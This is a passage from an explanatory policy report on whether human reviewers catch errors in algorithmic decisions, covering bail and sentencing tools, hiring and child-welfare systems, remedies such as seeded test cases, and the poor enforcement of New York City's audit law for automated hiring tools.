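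The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified them by comparing override rates. Years of experience did not distinguish them either, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the judges the researchers classed as more skilled.

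The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

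These judges had few of the advantages that courts usually offer. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and defence lawyers said little. In that respect the judges worked more like loan officers reviewing files than like trial judges.

Judges may have cared about something other than total misconduct, such as preventing violence, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only violent offences, and again weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results were similar, with 91% of judges doing worse than the algorithm in the weighted version. The less accurate judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial equality, since the more accurate judges tended to be fairer too. About a third of the judges had smaller racial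 gaps than the algorithm among defendants who posed the same risk.

Public scrutiny did not improve judges' decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024). Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to their usual rate shortly afterwards, but defendants' misconduct barely changed.

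### When judges have a different aim

The law in that city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but in sentencing, judges may have other legitimate reasons to depart from a risk score. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a tool that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison.

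They first compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score clearly influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison.

The researchers then compared offenders who were eligible for the tool with those who were not, before and after Virginia adopted it. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. They also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

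Age explains part of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of being locked up by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

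Many of these overrides were mistakes if the only aim is to prevent reoffending, but they may have been right if a sentence should also reflect how much someone is to blame. The error formula can't be used to settle this, because someone has to decide which outputs are wrong before calculating a catch rate.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial gaps statewide, but the gaps grew in the courts where it had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny. The study found that the tool reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, but that judges who used it still appeared to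 discriminate against Black offenders.

### Blame and race in Kentucky

Kentucky's experience suggests that reviewers respond to blame as well as to evidence. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they stop demanding money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), the release rate rose by four percentage points, but it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the recommendations.

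The effect on releases was small, but the recommendation changed how judges set bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases just below and just above the high-risk cutoff, before and after the law. The method of calculating risk had not changed, so she could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction. In these borderline cases, the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to let defendants go without money bail.

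Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if something goes wrong. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only if a released defendant commits a crime or fails to appear. A loan officer in the same position may catch many wrong approvals but few wrong refusals, which are what a legal right to review exists to correct.

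Reviewers can also reduce total errors while leaving one group with a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses 225 people from one group and 375 from another, and reviewers correct 40% of the wrong refusals in the first group and 24% in the second. Wrong refusals fall from 600 to 420, but the second group's share of them rises from about 63% to 68%.

Kentucky judges became more lenient overall but widened a racial gap. In an earlier version of her study, Albright (2023) found that the lenient recommendations increased the difference in how judges treated Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because of the uneven overrides described in the previous section. If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have treated people with the same score alike, although the scores could still have been biased.

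### Professionals overseeing a biased system

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers protect people from a system that discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

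The researchers needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other things, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not use either characteristic.

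Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group worked alone, one had advice from a fair model and one had advice from a generic model. The researchers told the group with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals who used the generic model followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

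The professionals often went against the model's advice. Even when it rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and on average they earned no more with AI than without it. Yet they followed it enough to take on some of the model's bias, and their own preferences influenced their choices as much as they did without AI.

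The professionals had no information about the applicants that the models lacked, except the gender and nationality that the fair models ignored. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they said they could add most by judging an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them little chance to do. They also said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, which is a problem for laws that rely on a deployer's own staff to prevent discrimination.

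### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a tool calculates from public records to estimate the child's risk of further involvement with child services.

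For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so screeners sometimes saw wrong scores. This in effect created seeded cases by accident, because researchers could later work out the correct scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to reject the tool's recommendation. In the policy brief *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) is otherwise sceptical of human oversight but cites this result as a reason not to abandon it.

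The screeners had heard the allegation, while the tool relied on records of the family's past. Two families could have the same score even though one caller had reported a toddler left alone that night and the other a teenager missing school. Screeners could also look up a family's history themselves, so a fault in the tool's inputs did not mislead them in the same way. They may not have noticed that a score was wrong, but the child is protected either way, because someone who decides mainly from the call and the file will depart more often from a distorted score than from an accurate one.

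The study compared the scores that screeners saw with the correctly calculated scores, not with what later happened to the children. It therefore shows that people can limit the damage when a tool malfunctions, which is easier than improving on a tool that works. Allegheny's screeners might not do as well if the error also appeared in the records they consulted.

In a later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed the screeners. They calculated that the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the screeners reduced it to 9%. The screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits.

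The effect on accuracy was less clear, and whether the smaller gap was fairer depends on how many children in each group needed help. The 20% figure is also hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide alone and the researchers had to assume how it would have done so. Still, overrides widened a racial gap in Kentucky and narrowed one in Allegheny, so a rule requiring a person to make the final decision could widen or narrow such gaps.

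The information a reviewer can gather may matter more than the mere presence of a reviewer. Kentucky's tool added points for people without a verified local address, but a manager at the Bail Project, a charity that helps defendants, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients returned to court with its help. A judge who knew that could correct the score. Similarly, a loan officer who phones a refused applicant may learn something missing from the model's data, whereas just rereading that data adds little.

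## Can human review be made to work better?

Several changes make reviewers less likely to follow a wrong output, but some also make them reject more correct ones. Warnings about doubtful cases and feedback on past decisions have done well in trials, although each result comes from a single experiment. The evidence for smaller caseloads is mostly indirect. Seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers mixed into the real work, are the most useful remedy for a regulator because they give a direct estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. Airports already use them to test baggage screeners.

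### Deciding before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees a recommendation first may look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to show the recommendation only after the reviewer has recorded a decision, which they can then change. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the image, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

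When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, the radiologists who decided first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The AI was usually right, so overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups. Both averaged about 190 seconds per image.

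The radiologists who decided first made little use of the AI afterwards, changing only 5% of their answers that conflicted with it. Officers at the hypothetical lender who behaved this way would in effect be deciding alone, which would make decisions worse if the model was more accurate than they were.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial in which doctors were more willing to change their minds. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases, some seeing the AI's analysis before giving their own and others afterwards. Doctors averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own analysis first, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The three-point difference could be due to chance. The AI alone scored just under 90%, and the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, so the trial mainly tested whether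 doctors could benefit from good advice.

The trial also showed a problem with letting the AI see the reviewer's answer. When the doctor went first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A lender that wanted two independent opinions would have to hide the loan officer's decision from its model.

Recording a first decision produces useful evidence even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The lender's log would show how often officers changed their minds after seeing the score. That would help settle whether the score influenced the decision, which Colorado otherwise has to presume.

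### Prompts and warnings

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept advice. In an online experiment, 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

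When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. Participants who faced one of the three obstacles followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. Participants without AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the obstacles restored less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all questions, including those where the AI was right, the obstacles did not significantly change accuracy.

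People may also tire of such prompts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the prompts that most reduce over-reliance are often frustrating or cumbersome to use. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, but an officer reviewing 10,000 applications a year would see the same prompt about 45 times a working day and might learn to click through it.

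A warning that appears only on doubtful cases requires less effort from the reviewer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

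The trial combined the two kinds of information, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light also gave the doctors a second automated judgment they could defer to. If the other models shared ChatGPT's mistake, a green light could make a doctor less likely to notice it. In the meal experiment, telling participants when the AI was uncertain did not significantly improve on an explanation alone, so the independent ratings may have helped in the trial.

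### Explanations and feedback

Experiments described earlier found that a fluent explanation can increase deference, and that explanations work better when they are easy to check. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in writing. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A reason such as "weak financial profile" is also easy to understand, but it gives a loan officer nothing to check against the file. A law that merely requires an explanation could therefore make review worse.

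In a 2022 online experiment that Walter ran with two colleagues, a simple explanation helped more participants recognise that an algorithm was biased, but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both their decisions and their ability to identify the bias. Walter thinks feedback is most promising where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same, since lessons about an old model may not apply to a new one.

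The lender would find it hard to give its officers balanced feedback. Because of selective labels, they would hear about wrong approvals but not wrong refusals, so they might become too cautious and refuse more people who would have repaid. To correct this, the lender could have an experienced officer decide a sample of refusals again without seeing the score.

### Training, time and second reviewers

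The evidence that training reduces deference is weak. In the Pakistan trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when the advice was wrong. The doctors in the traffic-light trial had also trained in AI, but the warnings raised their scores, so they still had room to improve after training.

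*What is Human in Judgment?* gives some reason for optimism. In that study, West Point cadets switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. The academy's selection of cadets could explain part of the difference. The cadets were, however, about as reluctant as the public to accept correct advice. The EDPS recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and how to respond. It cites research in which people who experienced failures during training later showed less automation bias.

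Reviewers also need time to use what they have learned. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes design workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops had no comparison group, so they don't show how many more errors people would catch with a smaller caseload.

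A lender with limited staff could follow the same approach and spend 20 minutes on each borderline refusal instead of ten minutes on every application. But the model may also be wrong about someone whose score is far below the threshold. Reviewing a random sample of the remaining files would help reveal such errors.

Adding a second reviewer is another way to spend more time on a case. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes" principle. In one, the second person checks the first person's decision, and in the other, both decide without knowing each other's answer. Deciding separately keeps the first reviewer's bias from influencing the second, but both may still follow the same wrong score.

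The benefit of a second reviewer also depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree. Suppose each of the lender's reviewers catches 30% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of right outputs, and that their mistakes are independent. One reviewer reduces wrong decisions from 1,000 to 880. If either of two reviewers can override the model, the total falls to about 846. If both must agree, the total is about 914, more than with one reviewer. A law that requires two signatures for an override could therefore leave more of the model's errors uncorrected than a law that requires one.

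### Equal paperwork

If staff must give reasons only when they disagree with an automated recommendation, agreeing is quicker. The Home Office tool described earlier works this way, according to Privacy International. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring staff to document their reasons for agreeing too, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

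The remedy removes an obvious incentive to agree, but it could produce thousands of identical sentences. If each reason took two minutes to write, the lender's staff would spend about 333 hours a year on 10,000 applications. A quicker version would require officers to name the document that most supports the decision and the one that most counts against it. An auditor could then check whether those documents are in the file and support what the officer wrote.

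### How airports use seeded cases

Baggage screeners rarely see a real bomb or gun, and people are more likely to miss things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examine in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. It works as follows:

1. The airport keeps a library of X-ray images of threats such as guns, knives and bombs.
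2. Software selects one and merges it into the X-ray image of a passenger's baggage.
3. The screener examines the combined image in the normal course of work.
4. The software tells the screener whether they found or missed the false threat, and records the result.
5. The airport calculates the share of false threats that each screener finds, called the hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

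The system tests screeners and gives them practice. It makes threats appear more often and provides feedback they would almost never get from real baggage. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the false threats on average.

The hypothetical lender could do something similar. A tester would take closed applications in which the documents clearly supported approval, remove identifying details and attach a recommendation to refuse. The tester would also prepare files that clearly supported refusal and attach a recommendation to approve. Officers would receive these files among their ordinary work. The tester would then count how many wrong recommendations the officers corrected and tell them which ones they had missed.

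The tester also needs to include files with correct recommendations. Without them, an officer who reversed every recommendation would catch every seeded error, and the test would not show that the officer also reverses correct recommendations.

### Estimating the catch rate

Suppose a regulator puts 100 wrong outputs into the lender's queue and officers correct 60. The estimated catch rate is 60%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

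1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

The margin is therefore about 9.6 percentage points either way, giving a range of roughly 50% to 70%. Halving the margin would take four times as many seeded cases. If the law required a catch rate of at least 60%, an office whose true rate was exactly 60% would fail nearly half of such tests by chance. A regulator could retest offices near the limit with a larger sample.

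The test measures the whole office more precisely than it measures any one officer. If ten officers each received ten of the cases and one of them caught six, that officer's true rate could be from about 30% to 80%. The margin of error for the whole office would also be wider if the test covered only a few officers whose abilities varied greatly.

Measuring the false-override rate requires a larger sample. By the error formula, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate improves a model that is wrong 10% of the time only if they wrongly change fewer than 6.7% of its right outputs. If officers changed five of 100 right outputs, the estimate would be 5%, but the margin of error would be about four points, so the true rate could be above or below that limit. With 50 wrong changes in 1,000 right outputs, the margin would shrink to about 1.4 points. The regulator could get most of these cases from ordinary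 files that an independent expert had decided again.

These estimates are reliable only if the seeded errors resemble real ones. If the tester plants only contradictions between a form and a payslip, officers could catch 60% of them and still often fail to notice that an applicant's drop in income is temporary. The tester should plant different kinds of error and report the catch rate for each.

### Can reviewers spot the seeds?

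Screeners can sometimes recognise a false threat because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport's system. They found that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when the threat was in a bag.

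The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would find. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on the false images also do better on a certification test. But the overstatement matters if the law sets a minimum catch rate, because an office could meet it by recognising the test cases.

Loan files might be easier to disguise than X-rays if the tester reused real documents and changed only the recommendation. An officer could still discover the test, but only by phoning the applicant. The tester could provide a working phone number and someone to answer it, or exclude cases that require a call. Excluding those cases would leave out the kind of checking that seems to make reviewers most useful.

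Officers may also become more careful because they know that seeds exist. This helps if seeding continues all year, but a one-week test could overstate how many errors they usually catch. Seeding also makes errors more common. Adding 100 wrong outputs would raise the lender's total only from 1,000 to 1,100, but it would double the total in a system with 100 real errors a year. An inspector could re-decide ordinary files to find real errors, then compare the share of those that officers caught with the share of seeds they caught.

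### Protecting real applicants

A seeded case must never lead to a decision about a real person. If the tester reversed the recommendation on a live application and the officer missed the error, the lender could refuse someone who should have had a loan. It is safer to use invented applicants or closed files with identifying details removed, and to have the software block any letter, payment or credit record from leaving the test.

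Test files could still harm real applicants by delaying their decisions. At ten minutes per file, 200 test files would take about 33 hours of staff time. A lender could manage this, but an emergency service could endanger people by sending a fake case to a busy reviewer. A simulation outside working hours would be safer for an emergency service, although staff might know it was a test and behave differently.

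### What the EDPS asks for

The EDPS paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate an output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role, such as a commitment to fair decisions. An inspector could check some of these more easily than others.

| Condition | What an inspector could check | What would be hard to establish |
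|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | Whether an override in a test case changes the final decision | Whether staff would use it under pressure |
| Information | What appears on the reviewer's screen and which records they can open | Whether they understand it |
| Freedom to override | Written authority, performance targets and disciplinary records | Informal pressure from managers |
| Fitting intentions | Bonuses and other incentives that conflict with the role | What the reviewer is trying to achieve |

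The EDPS gives examples of organisations that undermined the third and fourth conditions. In Poland's job centres, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the automated profile because they feared scrutiny from above. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many staff issued them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. An inspector who checked only whether staff had an override button would have missed both problems.

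The paper also recommends that organisations give reviewers enough time, suitable training and decent working conditions, and not make them scapegoats when a system fails. It calls for regular external audits of how reviewers behave and standard measures of their performance. Less helpfully, it suggests that operators might have to explain why they reject an output, without suggesting the same when they accept one.

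### What a law can require and verify

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check a deployer's compliance with the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for instance, that staff have been trained and that the system has a stop button, or could watch staff at work and test whether they detect and correct bad outputs. Checklists are cheap, but oversight that doesn't work can pass them. Tests are more informative but need time and expertise, and their results may not carry over to another workplace. The researchers suggest combining the two, for example by testing where a checklist leaves doubt.

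The effort of testing is a weaker objection when decisions are made from files. Comparing several interface designs would be a research project, but a seeded test only has to show whether one office catches errors. Reviewing the 200 test files in the earlier example would add about 2% to the lender's 1,670 hours of review a year, not counting the time needed to prepare them.

Several remedies leave records that a law could require and an inspector could check. Software can record whether an officer entered a decision before seeing the score, how many files they handled in a day, and whether a second person decided separately. It can also make officers fill in the same form whether they agree or disagree with the score. But these records don't prove that the officer thought about the case. An officer can enter "refuse" for everyone before seeing the scores, or leave a file open for ten minutes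 while doing something else.

A requirement to test the results of human review is harder to satisfy with empty procedures, provided that the deployer does not choose the test cases. A lender that wrote its own test could fill it with obvious errors. The regulator or an independent tester should therefore select the cases, keep them secret, and publish the catch rate and the false-override rate with their margins of error. The test could also include pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's nationality, to see whether officers correct errors equally often for both.

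Whether reviewers feel free to disagree depends much more on the organisation. A law can ban targets that penalise overrides, and inspectors can check staff evaluations for them, but the law can't easily stop a manager from showing displeasure when an officer overrules the model. If that pressure leads officers to miss errors, though, an ongoing seeded test should detect the effect even when nobody can document the cause.

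Walter proposed in 2023 that the AI Act require tests of whether people can judge and correct an algorithm's advice in each high-risk use. If human oversight failed to prevent harm or made it worse, the law would limit or prohibit reliance on that oversight. Under such a rule, a lender whose officers failed the test could give them more time or better information and test them again. If they still failed, the lender could no longer cite their review as the safeguard for a faulty model.

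## What do outcome-audit laws require, and are they obeyed?

An outcome auditor can count results without judging how carefully anyone thought, which is the hardest problem in enforcing human review. But someone still has to commission the audit, publish it and act on it. New York City has required audits of some automated hiring tools since July 2023, yet by late 2024 researchers could find them for only 31 organisations. Employers can often decide that the law doesn't apply to them, and those that publish a bad result don't have to change anything. Any consequences depend mostly on discrimination law, and federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the part that deals with unequal results.

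### What New York City's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, applies to employers and employment agencies that use software to screen candidates for a job or promotion. It covers only software that uses statistics or machine learning to produce a score, ranking, category or recommendation, so a program that only transcribes interviews is not covered. According to JD Supra (2023), a legal news site, the city's guidance applies the law to jobs at a New York office, including jobs done there only part of the time.

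An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer chooses the auditor, but the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool. It also excludes anyone who works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either.

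The auditor normally uses records of how the tool treated real candidates, which can come from several employers. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on this pooled data only if it contributed some of its own. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data and must explain where it came from. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm and how to interpret the evidence. An auditor may leave out data from certain periods, as long as the published summary discloses this.

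The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. This notice must explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A candidate who objects to the tool may therefore be able to avoid it only by not applying.

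### How to compute an impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply and the tool advances 461 to an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
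|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 245 | 49.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 216 | 43.2% | 0.88 |
| White | 800 | 380 | 47.5% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 81 | 40.5% | 0.85 |
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 180 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45.0% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 36 | 36.0% | 0.72 |

The ratios for women and for Black applicants are both above 0.8, the threshold in the federal four-fifths guideline, but the ratio for Black women is below it. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would miss this.

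When a tool scores applicants without selecting any, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This rate may not reflect how the employer uses the tool. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of candidates could select groups at very different rates even if equal shares of each scored above the median.

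An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must still give that group's numbers. In the invented example, this exception would apply to a group with fewer than 20 applicants.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the ratio of 0.72 and keep using the tool without explaining or correcting the gap. In a more extreme worked example from the city, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women above the median, a ratio of 0.33. The groups contain only 16 men and 12 women, but publishing that ratio would satisfy the audit requirement even with thousands of applicants. Other discrimination laws still apply to the employer.

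### How many employers publish an audit?

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that in the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits from 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the results and contacting employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

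These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use a covered tool, might still be looking for an auditor, might have chosen not to publish its audit, or might have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers had given up the tools, although the city was not enforcing the law.

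*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a later study, found more audits but raised doubts about their quality. The researchers spent hundreds of hours looking for audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published an audit. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, which the rules require employers to publish. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

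Some auditors used test data that could not have revealed discrimination. One gave fictional applicants randomly generated scores, which don't depend on an applicant's group. Another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and most of the rest used real records. But when several employers pooled their records, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

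The two studies counted unequal results differently. Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The results differ partly because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to be included in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also covered many more audits.

Published audits may make the tools look better than they are. In interviews for a companion study that Wright and colleagues cite, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below four-fifths for some group. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had taken down a report with low ratios, but could not establish why.

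An employer may have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. The penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year according to Wright and colleagues. A published ratio of 0.72 could become evidence for applicants in a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Until recently, an employer that published nothing also had little reason to expect a penalty from the city.

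### How an employer can stay outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition.

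Suppose two employers buy the same tool for scoring CVs. One must have it audited because, in deciding whom to interview, it gives the score 40% of the weight and gives 30% each to experience and a recruiter's opinion. The other doesn't need an audit because it gives the score 30% and the other factors 35% each. If all three factors tend to favour the same candidates, the two employers could interview nearly the same people.

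Few recruiters work with explicit weights, so one who sees both a score and a CV can say that the CV mattered more, and may sincerely believe it. The pilots in the flight-simulator research also misremembered what they had checked before following the automation. Some employers in the Cornell study told candidates that they didn't rely "solely" on automated tools, but the law still covers a tool that counts for more than any other factor. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

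Whether a person was already involved in a decision is obviously relevant to a law that guarantees human review. It is less relevant to an audit law, because unequal results can be measured either way. In the European Commission's experiment with HR and banking professionals, people who had the final say still adopted some of a biased model's preferences. New York's definition therefore excludes some tools that would be useful to audit, and an employer can avoid the audit by changing how it describes its recruiters' role.

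### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) summarises the report as finding that the city had not designed or put in place an effective enforcement system.

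The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias audits under the law, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

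Even a working complaints line would miss many violations, because a candidate can't easily tell whether an employer used a covered tool.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the results were posted. No court or agency has ruled on these, and several could involve the same company. The comparison shows that the department missed problems among employers that had at least partly complied. Because all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, it doesn't show how many others should have published one and didn't.

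DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations. Wright and colleagues had attributed weak enforcement partly to the law, which they thought gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed and found that the department could look for violations on its own initiative but rarely did.

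The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, check audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complained or to create a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations, though it said it might review some. Without a way to find employers that publish nothing, the department has little evidence about whether non-compliance is widespread.

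### What has changed in 2026

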